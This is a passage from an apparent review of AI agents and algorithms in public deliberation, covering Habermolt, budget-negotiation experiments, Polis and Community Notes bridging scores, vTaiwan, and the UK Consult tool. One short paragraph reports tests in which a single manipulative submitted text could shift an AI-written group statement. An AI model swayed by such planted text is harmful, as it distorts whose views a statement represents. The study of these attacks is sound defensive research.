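Low and colleagues conclude that statements become less representative as they become more actionable, because naming a deadline or a responsible body gives somebody a reason to object. This is the same problem as with "make it safe and pleasant". But the size of the trade-off depends heavily on which model judges the statements. GPT-5.4 mini rated the specific statement as much less representative of the agents than Habermolt's own, while Claude Haiku 4.5 rated it only six points less representative and nearly twice as actionable. With so few deliberations and no human judges, the result supports asking for a specific draft and letting people vote on it, but doesn't show how much agreement a council would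 lose by doing so.

Users could correct all of this, but only eight of the 91 people whose Habermolt agents had submitted an opinion ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied or may never have looked; the records don't show which. When a user corrected her agent's memory, the change affected only future opinions. Those already submitted kept the mistake unless she found and edited each one, so the more opinions her agent had submitted, the more work she faced. The platform also had no way to distinguish correcting an error from a change of mind.

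### How instructions affect an agent's influence

Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, studied what makes one agent more influential than another. They began with 1,000 simulated discussions in which agents for fictional people wrote rules for large groups of AI agents. Every discussion ended at the first opportunity because the agents already agreed, and the fictional people were easily satisfied with the text. The researchers therefore had the agents divide a budget between four priorities instead, so that more for one meant less for another.

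They ran 5,947 of these budget discussions, each with agents built on five different language models, and randomly varied the agents' instructions. To measure influence, they compared the percentages $b_k$ that a fictional person wanted for the four priorities with the percentages $g_k$ in the group's final budget:

$$100 - \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{4} |b_k - g_k|$$

A score of 100 means the group adopted a person's budget exactly. If the person wanted a split of 40, 30, 20 and 10 and the group settled on 25 each, the score would be 80.

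Agents had more influence when their principals told them to write longer messages or be less cooperative. Stating the exact percentages wanted also helped, more than exaggerating them did. Agents that spoke later did better, as did those built on Claude Opus 5. Those built on Mistral Large did worse than the rest. It made no significant difference whether an agent argued from logic or personal stories.

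Honest figures worked better than exaggerated ones, which is encouraging. But a resident who knows to tell her agent to write at length and concede little would get more of what she wants than a neighbour who tells his to be agreeable, even if their views deserve equal weight. Limiting every agent to one message per round didn't prevent this. With almost 6,000 discussions, even a slight advantage can be statistically significant, so the tests are better evidence that these advantages exist than that they would decide a real budget.

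### What people thought of being represented

Anthis and colleagues then ran a preregistered study, which means that they published their hypotheses before collecting data. A total of 746 Americans each tried three ways of setting a budget for AI safety:

- In the direct discussion, the participant argued with four AI agents that played other people.
- With an AI representative, the participant gave an interview and an agent took their place in the discussion.
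- With a single AI, one model interviewed the participant and wrote the budget without any discussion.

On a scale from 1 to 10, average satisfaction was 7.6 for the direct discussion, 6.9 for the representative and 6.1 for the single AI. Most people preferred to take part themselves. Anthis and colleagues also report that representatives recovered 68 per cent of the satisfaction gap and 82 per cent of the fairness gap between the single AI and direct discussion. These figures don't mean that 68 per cent of people were satisfied. They put the single AI at 0 per cent and direct discussion at 100 per cent, and give the representative's position between them. The position depends on which questions people answered:

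| Measure | Representative's lead over the single AI | Direct discussion's lead over the single AI | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness of the procedure | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |
| Satisfaction questionnaire | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Comparison of all three at the end | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |
| Satisfaction during the process | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |

The leads are in standard deviations, and the first row doesn't divide exactly because of rounding. The last two shares are calculated from the published leads, although the paper highlights only the two higher shares. Fairness ratings didn't differ significantly between the representative and the direct discussion. But people were rating how fair the process seemed, and the influence of an agent's instructions would have been hard for them to see.

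Accuracy explained almost none of the remaining satisfaction gap. Participants generally agreed that their agent had represented them accurately and hadn't said things they wouldn't say, but they still preferred to speak for themselves. One complained of having "no agency in the discussion". This fits Lazar and Manuali's argument that taking part has value in itself, which a more accurate agent wouldn't provide.

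The direct discussion contained only one human, so the study offers little evidence about how representatives compare with a meeting of neighbours. When the researchers asked participants to imagine a discussion with other people, half preferred that discussion and half preferred an agent. Participants also changed their minds when an agent represented them. Their own budgets moved by an average of 13.9 percentage points, compared with 15.4 in direct discussion. The movement may reflect learning, or a wish to go along with a result they had just seen.

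Participants liked being represented by an agent better, relative to direct discussion, when the researchers had made the agent less cooperative. One person with a milder agent felt that the agent had been "steamrolled". Stubborn agents are also more influential, so people have two reasons to choose one. If everyone did, the advantage might disappear and the group might find it harder to compromise.

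### Whether agents reason as people do

An agent that describes its principal's opinion accurately may still respond to other people's arguments in a way she wouldn't. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, examines this with a measure based on Niemeyer and Dryzek's inter-subjective rationality. Participants rate statements about an issue and rank the policy options. For each pair of participants, researchers calculate how similar their ratings $C$ and their rankings $P$ are, using a correlation $\rho$. The Deliberative Reason Index is

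$$\text{DRI} = 1 - \frac{2}{n_p}\sum_{(i,j)} \big|\rho(C_i,C_j) - \rho(P_i,P_j)\big|,$$

where $n_p$ is the number of pairs. The index is high when people who think alike about an issue also want similar policies, and people who think differently want different ones.

Flechtner's evidence comes from 1,980 runs with groups of five AI agents on 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies. A third of the runs were controls with no discussion.

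| | AI agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the discussion, such as respect and giving reasons (0 to 4) | 2.94 | 2.98 |
| Rise in the DRI | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Diversity of views beforehand | 6.5 | 18.8 |
| Change in diversity | up 0.3 to 0.4 | down 1.2 |

The agents talked like good deliberators, but the consistency of their views improved much less. Flechtner calls this a *deliberative deficit* and argues that it undermines projects that use agents as citizens' representatives, including Habermolt. The main runs are weak evidence for that conclusion because their agents didn't speak for anyone. Most also had the same model and instructions, so it isn't surprising that they began with similar views.

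In a more relevant pilot of 60 discussions, Flechtner gave agents different value profiles based on clusters of real survey answers. Their views were then more diverse than people's, at 27.7, but the DRI still didn't rise. Agreement on considerations rose about as much among agents (0.066) as among people (0.077), but agreement on policies rose only among people. Flechtner overstates this difference by calling it a reversal of the human pattern.

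It isn't obvious that a representative should behave otherwise. If the trader's agent is given a good argument for closing the street and keeps voting to leave it open, its vote may differ from the one she would have cast after hearing the argument at the meeting. If the agent switches to closing the street, it changes her vote without consulting her. It is probably safer for the agent to report the argument to her, though she would then have to spend time on it.

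Flechtner also cites a comparison of 54 language models with 526 people who had deliberated on the same issues. On average, the people scored 0.34 on the index and the models scored 0.18, although 31 of the models scored about the same as the people. The models had no information about any individual, so the result reflects their default reasoning, which matters most when an agent's memory contains little about a topic. Current models are stronger, but the reasoning models in the comparison did no better than the others, so greater ability may not be enough to close the gap.

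Evidence conflicts on whether agents' positions converge as they talk. *The Social Laboratory* (Reza, 2025) ran 362 debates, each between two agents with different personas. Their final positions had an average similarity of 0.88, though nobody had told them to agree. Flechtner's agents moved slightly apart. Reza used a small model and compared the text of the final positions, but two texts about the same subject can be similar even if they disagree. Flechtner compared survey answers, which are better evidence of an agent's position.

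### Agents built from lawmakers' records

Elected politicians leave a public record, so an agent can represent them without a private interview. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* describes agents for 138 Swiss lawmakers from six parties. The researchers used votes, speeches and party documents from 2003 to 2023 to give each agent a searchable map of its lawmaker's positions. They tested the agents on 12 proposals that went to a popular vote between 2024 and 2026. Each agent wrote a position that had to match the lawmaker's actual vote. A mediator drafted party statements of up to 200 tokens, and the agents rated and criticised them over five rounds.

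The researchers compared these statements with the parties' press releases. They grouped lawmakers into factions by their voting records and counted a faction as covered if its agents gave the text an average rating of at least 3.75 out of 5. The agents' statements covered clearly more factions than the party's press release in 47 of 62 cases. This happened in 10 of 12 cases for the Social Democrats and 9 of 10 for the centrist Die Mitte, but only 7 of 11 for the right-wing Swiss People's Party.

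No lawmaker rated any of the texts, and the agents that scored the statements had also helped to improve them. The researchers checked the agents by comparing their ratings of press releases with ratings a model produced from the same lawmakers' speeches on those proposals. The correlation was 0.68 for the Social Democrats but only 0.25 for Die Mitte and 0.22 for the People's Party. Die Mitte therefore had one of the best results even though its agents were among the least reliable. When the researchers compared the texts again using the speeches, Die Mitte still showed clear improvements in 6 of 7 cases, but the liberal FDP's clear improvements fell from 9 of 10 cases to 3 of 7.

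The thesis acknowledges that a statement covering more factions can still hide disputes that voters need to know about, because it works minority concerns into a single party voice. Press releases also serve a different purpose, since parties often write them to appear united. The comparison is therefore better evidence that agents can find neglected concerns than that they can replace the party's own account.

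The thesis includes separate tests of whether someone can deliberately manipulate the model writing a group's statement through the text they submit. These tests used opinions from UK citizens, not the lawmaker agents. A single manipulative text could often change the statement's position, particularly when the group was evenly divided. Defences reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

### Wider participation on unequal terms

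Delegation could still make influence more equal than it is in meetings, where confident people with free time tend to dominate. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of modelling work, describes simulations in which delegating to artificial agents spread influence more evenly and satisfied minorities more often. This is compatible with the budget discussions, because the review concerns agents that act within set constraints, whereas Anthis and colleagues let each principal's instructions vary. A platform could limit every agent to the same number of words, randomise the speaking order and ask all users for exact preferences. Standardising how readily agents compromise would be harder, because some people have good reason not to compromise, and making all agents equally agreeable would take away some of their principals' control.

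Platforms also have to decide whether everyone should use the same model. If users bring their own, those with a more persuasive model have an advantage. If everyone uses one model, its tendencies may shape every opinion, and its developer gains much power over the discussion. Using different models seems to reduce homogeneity less than one might expect. On Habermolt, agents that users ran themselves, presumably on a wider range of models, wrote opinions as similar to one another as those of the platform's own agents, with a similarity of 0.747. Flechtner's mixed groups of models began with a diversity of about 9.5, which was higher than 6.5 but only half the human figure. A shared model with a proper interview on each topic may therefore preserve more differences than a mixture of models working from old notes.

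More detailed interviews create a privacy risk, because a file that describes someone's politics well enough for an agent to argue on their behalf would also help anyone who wanted to monitor or manipulate them. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* adds that people who trust their agents may stop trying to understand what they are voting for. The thesis suggests either giving citizens control of their own models and data, or using public records to build agents only for elected representatives. The second option avoids private profiles but gives ordinary residents no new way to make their views known.

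A platform could prevent many mistakes by asking users to approve each opinion before it counts. That would take up much of the time that delegation saves, and many people probably wouldn't respond, since only eight of Habermolt's 91 users made revisions. Low and colleagues propose alerting users when an opinion is especially likely to misrepresent them. But a language model would have to estimate that likelihood, and in the DeliberationBank tests such models were poor at judging whether a text represented a particular person.

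## Platforms that rank opinions by agreement across groups

A language model used to represent someone's opinions can get them wrong. Polis, an open-source platform that activists, governments and companies have used since 2012, avoids this risk because it ranks statements using only votes, without interpreting what people write. Its ranking method, called bridging, places statements higher when groups that usually disagree approve of them. The social network X uses bridging to decide which fact-checks to display, and Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders used it in 2024 to write joint demands during the war in Gaza.

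### How Polis turns votes into groups

The platform's designers, Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe a process that runs continuously while people vote:

1. An organiser asks an open question and writes some opening statements.
2. Participants see one statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They can add short statements of their own, but they can't reply to anyone else's.
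3. The software builds a vote matrix with a row for each person and a column for each statement. It enters 1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass, fills each gap with the average vote on that statement, and drops people who cast fewer than seven votes.
4. *Principal component analysis* finds the two directions in which people's votes differ most, and the software uses them to place everyone on a flat map. People with few votes would land near the middle, so the software moves them outwards. Someone who voted on 25 of 100 statements ends up twice as far from the centre.
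5. A clustering method divides the map into groups of people who are close together. It tries between two and five groups and keeps the number that gives the clearest separation.
6. The software lists the statements that best distinguish each group, and gives every statement a score for agreement across the groups.

That last figure is the *group-informed consensus* score. If $A_g$ people in group $g$ agree with statement $c$ and $N_g$ people in the group voted on it, the score is

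$$C(c) = \prod_{g} \frac{1 + A_g(c)}{2 + N_g(c)}.$$

Each fraction estimates the chance that a member of the group agrees. The added 1 and 2 set the estimate at one half when nobody has voted.

In the bypass town described earlier, 36 of the 60 people in group A and 22 of the 40 in group B approved statement Y. If everybody voted, its score is

$$\frac{37}{62} \times \frac{23}{42} \approx 0.60 \times 0.55 \approx 0.33.$$

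Statement X had more supporters, but it scores only 0.02 because all 60 were in group A. *Group Informed Consensus*, by the Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit that develops Polis, presents this way of scoring as a defence against the tyranny of the majority. One small group united against a statement can keep the statement's score low even if every other group supports it unanimously.

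A high score can also come from very few votes. If only two people from each group have voted on a statement and all four agree, it scores 0.56 and outranks Y. Readers of a Polis report should therefore check how many people voted on the top statements.

Remesh, the similar platform whose discussions supplied data for the tests of selection rules, scores a statement by its lowest approval rate in any group, whereas Polis multiplies the groups' approval rates together. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) shows that the two methods can rank statements differently. Suppose two statements each get 60 supporters from a group of 70 people and a group of 30. The first is supported by 42 people in the large group and 18 in the small one, which is 60 per cent of each. The second is supported by 30 people in each, which is 43 per cent of the large group and all of the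 small one. Remesh ranks the first statement higher, by 0.60 to 0.43. Polis ranks the second higher, by 0.43 to 0.36, although most of the larger group doesn't support it.

### Ride-hailing in Taiwan

Polis had its first large test in national policy in 2015, when Taiwan was deciding how to regulate Uber. Volunteers from g0v, a community of civic-minded programmers, had helped set up vTaiwan, a process that combined online discussion with face-to-face meetings. They invited taxi drivers, Uber drivers, passengers and the general public to a Polis conversation, and bought Facebook ads to reach a wider mix of people. Nearly 2,000 people took part, and about 100 of them wrote almost 200 statements. Moderators removed statements that were unclear, irrelevant or repetitive. The analysis also excluded people who had cast too few votes, which left 98 statements and 1,238 people.

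The map showed one group for Uber and one against. MIT Technology Review reported that the group against was about twice as large, but that both sides then began writing statements their opponents might accept, and that seven of these won almost universal approval. Wording made a large difference. People who opposed Uber tended to reject the claim that taxi drivers "have bad manners", but they didn't dispute that taxi service could improve. Both groups wanted drivers to carry liability insurance, which is specific enough to write into a rule. Both also wanted fair regulation, but they disagreed about whether Uber was already regulated enough.

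Blair and colleagues write that Polis informed Taiwan's ride-hailing policy, and the insurance requirement is a good example of something officials could use. But nobody can say what the government would have done without the exercise, because there was no comparison case.

Sources differ on vTaiwan's wider record. Yang and Bachmann (2025), in *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms*, credit it with more than 200,000 participants and contributions to 26 pieces of legislation. vTaiwan itself says that it discussed 26 issues and that 80 per cent of them led to government action, which needn't mean a law. According to Participedia, a database of participation projects, vTaiwan's mailing list had 200,000 people in 2020, not all of whom take an active part.

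The vTaiwan process later lost much of its influence. The Living Library's *Was vTaiwan such a big flop, after all?* quotes Jason Hsu, a former legislator who helped create vTaiwan, as saying that no major decision had used it since 2018. Hsu explained that legislators "don't take it seriously" because the government had no duty to adopt the recommendations. A volunteer writing in g0v's shared notes similarly says that the process improved dialogue with the government but did little for public trust, because it couldn't make officials answer or act.

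Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, replies that vTaiwan was a prototype, and that the government built parts of it into its own platform, Join, with participation officers in every ministry. This fairly answers the charge that the experiment left nothing behind, but it doesn't give participants a right to a response on vTaiwan itself. Volunteers now run vTaiwan without direct government support, according to a case study by the group People Powered quoted in the Japanese post *vTaiwanは2025年現在は政府支援を受けていない* (2025). They are still active, and in December 2024 they used Polis in a consultation on Taiwan's proposed basic law on AI.

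### How Community Notes discounts one-sided support

Community Notes lets users of X attach corrections or context to other people's posts. Contributors rate each proposed note, and X shows it publicly only if people with different viewpoints find it helpful. Nobody sorts the raters into groups. The system infers their viewpoints from how they have rated other notes, using a model that Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, set out as

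$$\hat{v}(s,p) = \mu + i_p + i_s + f_p \cdot f_s.$$

Here $\hat v(s,p)$ is the predicted rating of note $s$ by person $p$. The overall mean $\mu$ is how readily people rate notes as helpful, and $i_p$ is how generous this rater is. The factors $f_p$ and $f_s$ place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints, which often resembles left and right. Their product is positive when both are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The note intercept $i_s$ is the support that remains after the model accounts for the other terms. In X's published rules, a note generally needs an intercept of about 0.40.

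For example, suppose "helpful" counts as 1, "unhelpful" counts as 0, and $\mu$ is 0.2. Ninety raters lean right, with a factor of 1, ten lean left, with a factor of −1, and none is unusually generous.

| | Partisan note | Bridging note |
|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning raters who find it helpful | 90% | 75% |
| Left-leaning raters who find it helpful | 10% | 75% |
| Helpful ratings out of 100 | 82 | 75 |
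| Note's viewpoint factor | 0.4 | 0 |
| Note's intercept | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| Shown? | No | Yes |

For the partisan note, the predictions are 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.9 on the right and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.1 on the left. The partisan note has more helpful ratings than the bridging note, but shared viewpoint accounts for much of that support in the model.

If only right-leaning people had rated the partisan note, their ratings would determine only the sum of its intercept and its factor, 0.7. The model penalises large values, and in X's original design the penalty on intercepts is five times as heavy as the penalty on factors. The total penalty is smallest with an intercept of about 0.12 and a factor of 0.58, so 90 per cent approval from one side alone is far from enough.

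Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues estimated in 2025 that attaching a note to a misleading post reduced its subsequent reposts by about 46 per cent. Over the post's whole life the reduction was under 12 per cent, because most of the sharing had happened before the note appeared.

The main weaknesses are therefore that notes appear late or not at all. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas found in 2025 that more than 90 per cent of the roughly 1.7 million notes written since 2021 had never been published. For published notes, the average wait had fallen from over 100 days in 2022 to about two weeks. Some of the unpublished notes were surely bad, so not all of them count as failures. But an accurate note on a divisive subject can stay hidden simply because one side dislikes it, and posts on such subjects are often the ones that most need correcting.

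AI might shorten the wait. In July 2025 X began a pilot that let AI systems write notes, which people still had to rate under the same rule. De, Baxter and colleagues (2025) tested *Supernotes*, in which a language model combines existing notes into new ones and selects the versions that a varied group would probably find helpful. Participants preferred these to the best existing note about 75 per cent of the time. The method searches for wording that people will approve, which is what Volpe objects to in AI mediators, though here readers can check a note against its sources. Writing notes faster also won't help much if too few people are available to rate them.

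### Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

Between April and July 2024, Konya and colleagues worked with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of civil society groups, to find out what peacebuilders on different sides could still agree on. They treated Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel as three groups, because dividing participants only into Israelis and Palestinians might have marginalised the third group. Each group first held its own dialogue on Remesh. About 120 people then joined a shared dialogue in Hebrew, Arabic and English.

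In every dialogue, participants answered questions anonymously and voted on one another's answers. The team selected answers that either had high approval even in the group that approved of them least or did well under the Community Notes model. A language model merged the selected answers into a few clear statements, native speakers corrected them, and representatives of the different sides reviewed the results. Participants then voted on the final text without any AI involvement, so a mistake by the language model could count as agreement only if people endorsed it.

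The separate dialogues also produced "red lines", things people would not accept from the other side. One of the Israeli Jewish group's red lines was justification of the attack of 7 October 2023. Facilitators worried that this red line would stop anyone from discussing why the attack happened, so they settled on a distinction between explaining its causes and calling it morally right. People found that distinction by talking, and a ranking of existing statements could not have supplied it.

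The joint dialogue agreed on five demands to world leaders, each with at least 90 per cent support in every group. Participants ranked "an immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages" first. They also agreed on five messages to people in the region:

| Message | Agreement in the least favourable group | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| Condemn violence and promote human dignity | 93% | 1 |
| Demand an end to occupation and settlement expansion | 84% | 2 |
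| Press governments to end hostilities and negotiate | 92% | 3 |
| Recognise both peoples' right to self-determination | 96% | 4 |
| Create a regional coalition against violence and extremism | 92% | 5 |

These figures are remarkable for wartime, but the participants were peacebuilders who had chosen to take part. Konya and colleagues say that the results don't represent the Israeli and Palestinian publics, and that without a controlled comparison they can't tell what any part of the method contributed.

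### Why bland statements do well

Konya and colleagues warn that bridging may have "a natural bias towards anodyne statements". Statements of this kind, such as "make it safe and pleasant" in the shopping street example, give nobody a reason to object.

Bridging makes it harder for specific statements to succeed, but it doesn't rule them out. Of the peacebuilders' five messages, the one about occupation had the lowest agreement but came second in priority, so a platform that ranked by agreement alone would have put it last. But the demand for a ceasefire and the release of hostages was specific, and 92 per cent of the least favourable group supported it.

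Asking people to rank the statements, as Konya and colleagues did, is probably the simplest remedy. The designers of Polis have considered letting participants mark a statement as important to them. *Probably Approximately Consensus* (2026) points out that people may approve of a statement only because they take it for granted, and proposes a measure of common ground that also accounts for how salient an issue is. Blair and colleagues suggest giving platitudes less weight, but then a moderator or a language model has to decide what counts as a platitude.

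### Who decides where the groups are?

A bridging score depends on where the lines between groups fall. Suppose the bypass town votes on two more statements. "Take the southern route" has the support of everyone except two people in group B and ten people in group A who live beside that route. "Hold an inquiry into the traffic forecasts" has 70 per cent support everywhere. The Polis formula gives these scores:

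| | Two groups (60 and 40) | Three groups (50, 40 and the ten neighbours) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the southern route | 0.76 | 0.08 |
| Hold an inquiry | 0.48 | 0.32 |

The winner has changed even though nobody changed their vote. The ten neighbours barely affect the result as part of group A, but they can block the road as a separate group. A persistent minority therefore has a veto only if the software identifies it as a group, which may not happen. In the Uber conversation, the two directions on the map captured about 28 per cent of the variation in people's votes, so a minority that differed from the rest in some other way would not have stood out.

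Gelauff's *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026) examines 119 Polis conversations with at least 100 participants each. Polis always divides participants into at least two groups, even in a town with no real split, and it reported exactly two in about three-quarters of these conversations. When Gelauff recalculated the number of groups from the final votes, it changed in 42 of the 112 conversations where recalculation was possible. The live software starts each calculation from the previous one, so the result depends partly on the order in which votes arrived. Gelauff doesn't claim that the recalculated groups are better, but officials should be cautious about announcing that a town has two camps because Polis reported two groups.

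The Computational Democracy Project acknowledges that the score can vary significantly with the groups, and says the clustering method should therefore be chosen carefully. According to its page *Opinion Groups*, the groups are also worth keeping because they let participants see where they stand and what people who think differently believe. This benefits pluralism, since an ordinary list of popular statements shows neither.

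Other methods would group people differently. Grossi (2026) notes in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* that standard clustering can leave some people far from the centre of their own group, and points to fairer alternatives. Yang and Bachmann cut the map into slices like a pizza, with about the same number of people in each. This is easy to explain but can separate people who think alike.

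Blair and colleagues avoid relying on a single division. They let every statement $y$ divide people into those who approve of it and those who don't. One of their measures takes the lower of statement $x$'s two approval rates for each division, and averages the results over all $m$ statements:

$$B(x) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{y} \min\{a_{x|y},\ a_{x|\bar{y}}\}.$$

They tested this on ballots from the 2007 French presidential election, on which voters could approve of several candidates. The centrist François Bayrou, who had 47 per cent approval, came first under the new measure but 11th of 12 under Polis's method.

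They also removed votes at random and found that Polis's ranking became unreliable when more than half were missing. Real Polis conversations typically lack about 85 per cent of possible votes, but the test probably exaggerates the problem because it had only 16 candidates. With 85 per cent of votes missing, a typical voter in the test has two or three votes left, and Polis drops anyone with fewer than seven. In a real conversation with 100 statements, a voter missing the same share would still have about 15.

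The choice of formula can change which statement ranks first, even when the votes are the same. Blair and colleagues applied three measures to a Polis conversation about Seattle's $15 minimum wage. The top statement under Polis's own measure was a worry that customers would face higher prices and spend less. Under the measure above, the top statement was that no business should pay less than a livable wage. Under a third measure, based on how much a statement's supporters disagree about everything else, it was one that called the policy "a good if imperfect start". A city official could take the first statement as a warning and the other two as encouragement.

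Some evidence suggests that people feel better represented by other methods. Gelauff cites a randomised trial by Venkat (2024) in which a nationally representative sample felt better represented by a summary based on social choice theory than by one from Polis. Similarly, in tests on recorded opinions, Hafid and colleagues found that bridging usually left more people unrepresented than proportional rules did.

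### Control over what people vote on

Participants can vote only on the statements that the platform shows them. Small and colleagues reply that participants write many of those statements themselves, so Polis moves power over the agenda away from the organisers. They argue that a fixed poll would have missed much of the agreement about Uber. This is a good answer when the alternative is an opinion poll, but organisers still have a great deal of control. In Gelauff's conversations, organisers wrote a median of 23 opening statements and rejected about 45 per cent of the roughly 37,000 that participants submitted. Polis doesn't tell participants whether a moderator has accepted their statement.

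People passed more often on rejected statements that had at least ten votes before rejection than on comparable statements, but they didn't disagree significantly more. This suggests that many of the rejected statements were unclear or off topic, so rejection isn't necessarily censorship. Small and colleagues admit that the system relies on "benevolent moderators" and that moderation can introduce bias.

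The software also influences which statements people see. Its usual formula gives priority to statements that are new, that divide the groups or that people agree with. If two equally divisive statements have ten votes each, one that everybody supports is 121 times as likely to appear next as one that everybody rejects. After 30 votes each, it is 961 times as likely. This saves people from voting on ideas with little support, but an unpopular statement may disappear before the people who would support it arrive. The Uber conversation came before this feature, and a bug disabled it between March 2025 and July 2026. Researchers could measure the feature's effect by comparing conversations from that period with others.

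Participants may see the results while they are still voting, so it is also unclear whether Polis measures opinion or changes it. The Computational Democracy Project's *Criticisms of the Methodology* accepts that either purpose is open to criticism and invites more research. An organiser who mainly wants to measure opinion can hide the map, but then participants won't be shown where they agree.

Organisers also have to choose between a short list of statements and one that residents can keep adding to. The median participant voted on 93 per cent of the statements when few were available, compared with 15 per cent in open-ended conversations. A short list gives officials a fuller record of what people think about each statement, but someone has to exclude other residents' statements.

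## Case reports from public consultations that used AI

Most of what is known about AI in real consultations comes from reports by the organisers. A good report records what they asked, how many people answered, what the software did with the answers and what officials received. It can show that a method works under a deadline and reveal faults that nobody had thought to test for. But it can't show that the software affected a decision, let alone improved it, because nobody runs the same consultation both with and without the software. Organisers also tend to write up the consultations that went well.

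### Consult and the officials who checked it

The UK government runs about 600 public consultations a year, and some draw more than 100,000 responses. Its in-house AI team, i.AI, built a tool called Consult to sort the responses. Consult reads every answer to a question and proposes a list of themes. Officials edit the list, and a language model then labels each answer with one or more of the themes.

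The first live test of Consult was a Scottish consultation on licensing non-surgical cosmetic procedures. According to the Scottish Government's *Regulation and licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures*, 2,075 individuals and 132 organisations responded between December 2024 and February 2025. In *Consult Evaluation*, Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025) report that six officials then divided up the answers and checked and corrected the labels Consult had given each one. The evaluators work for i.AI, so they were assessing their own team's product, but they published enough detail for others to question their conclusions.

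They measured agreement with an F1 score, which penalises both missed and wrongly added themes. If $P$ is the share of Consult's themes that the official kept, and $R$ is the share of the official's themes that Consult had found, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2}{1/P + 1/R}.$$

If Consult found only theme A and an official chose A and C, $P$ is 1, $R$ is 0.5 and the score is 0.67. The average score was 0.76, and officials left the labels unchanged for 60 per cent of answers. In an earlier evaluation, two human reviewers' choices scored 0.81 when compared with each other, and the reviewers chose identical themes 62 per cent of the time.

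On these figures, Consult's labels match an official's nearly as closely as two officials' labels match each other. The comparison probably overstates the agreement, because the Scottish officials saw Consult's labels before they decided. They spent a median of 23 seconds per answer, and someone in a hurry may leave a doubtful label unchanged. In the food-benefits study, the human annotator often adopted a model's reading after seeing it.

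Makinson and colleagues argue that the ranking of themes matters more to policy than exact counts, and they call the two rankings "near-identical". Their figures for one of the six questions show what such a ranking can hide:

| Theme | Times Consult found it | Times officials found it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 318 | 250 |
| B | 277 | 329 |
| C | 109 | 142 |
| D, E and F together | 182 | 207 |
| The four rarest together | 74 | 100 |

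The officials' corrections changed which theme came first. They also raised the count for the four rarest themes by about a third, but none of those themes moved in the ranking. On four of the other five questions, one theme moved by four or five places.

Consult did worse on answers that fitted no theme. Officials used the label "Other" 793 times, and Consult used it 47 times. In about a third of the cases where officials added "Other", they also removed Consult's label "No Reason Given". Without their check, some people who had given a reason would have been recorded as giving none. Officials sometimes used "Other" for general hostility or by mistake, so not every use marked a missed argument. They later found that most of the missing themes had been on Consult's original long list and had disappeared when the list was shortened. Keeping the longer list would therefore be an easy way to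 protect unusual views.

Officials in the Scottish trial looked at every answer. In a 2025 press release, the UK government said that Consult would soon be used in major consultations without officials checking every answer, although they would still review the themes and could search the answers on a dashboard. By 2026 Consult had supported 38 live consultations across ten departments, and the government plans to offer it to all central departments from 2027. The Scottish officials also wanted to stop checking everything, but they didn't yet trust the labels enough. If an argument is wrongly labelled "No Reason Given", officials using a dashboard will miss it unless they think to look under that label. They could read all the answers with that label and a random sample of the rest, which would take far less time than reading everything.

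A later result seems to justify more trust. Consult sorted over 50,000 responses to a review of the water sector in about two hours, for around £240. Government Technology's *AI tool helping to save taxpayers' money* reports that Consult agreed with at least one of two expert groups almost 83 per cent of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55 per cent of the time. But matching either of two groups is easier than matching one in particular. If "agree" means choosing exactly the same themes, Consult could match at most one group on the 45 per cent of answers where the groups differed, so it must have matched both on between 38 and 55 per cent of all answers. Its average agreement with a single group was therefore between about 60 and 69 per cent, which is still higher than the experts' agreement with each other, but by less than the 83 per cent figure suggests.

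The Scottish Government published an analysis and revised its proposals, and the resulting bill became law on 12 May 2026, according to a request quoted in its *Non-surgical Procedures and Functions of Medical Reviewers (Scotland) Bill queries* (2026). The government had also met and corresponded with interested groups, so nobody can tell which changes came from the consultation, or whether any came from the way Consult sorted the responses.

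### When most of the respondents aren't people

Sorting comments accurately is of little use if they don't come from the public. In October 2023 the UK government asked for views on its plans to stop the next generation from smoking and to restrict vaping. *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024) reports 118,756 responses, of which the health department judged that automated programs had submitted 90,835, or 76 per cent. The department analysed the other 27,921.

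Nason Maani of the University of Edinburgh and Anna Gilmore of the University of Bath later studied the responses the department had removed. They published their paper in *Tobacco Control* in October 2026. The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) summarises the paper, and Bot Mutiny's blog post *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) gives more of its figures. All but two of the flagged responses answered only three questions, and over 99.9 per cent of those opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. If the department had counted every response, 81.3 per cent of respondents would have appeared to oppose the restrictions, but 79.6 per cent of the responses it accepted supported them.

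The department said that the flagged responses didn't follow the path a person takes through the form, and that many were duplicates sent rapidly from a few internet addresses. This is convincing evidence of automation. But Maani and Gilmore couldn't verify the classification because the department refused to release the technical data. They also couldn't say who sent the responses. The Guardian described the bots as AI, but Maani and Gilmore don't say what technology the bots used, and a simple script could have sent the responses.

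A department that deletes three-quarters of the responses to its consultation, nearly all of them hostile to its proposal, should want an outsider to confirm that it was right. Anyone whose response it deleted by mistake has lost all influence over the result and will probably never find out. The department could let an independent auditor see the technical data in confidence.

The rules for combining opinions don't protect against the bots, because they all assume that each response comes from a different person. On a slate of four statements, each place would represent about 29,700 responses, so the bots would be entitled to three of the four. A bridging method such as Polis could do even worse, because if it put the bots in a group of their own, they could block any statement in favour of restrictions, however many real people supported it.

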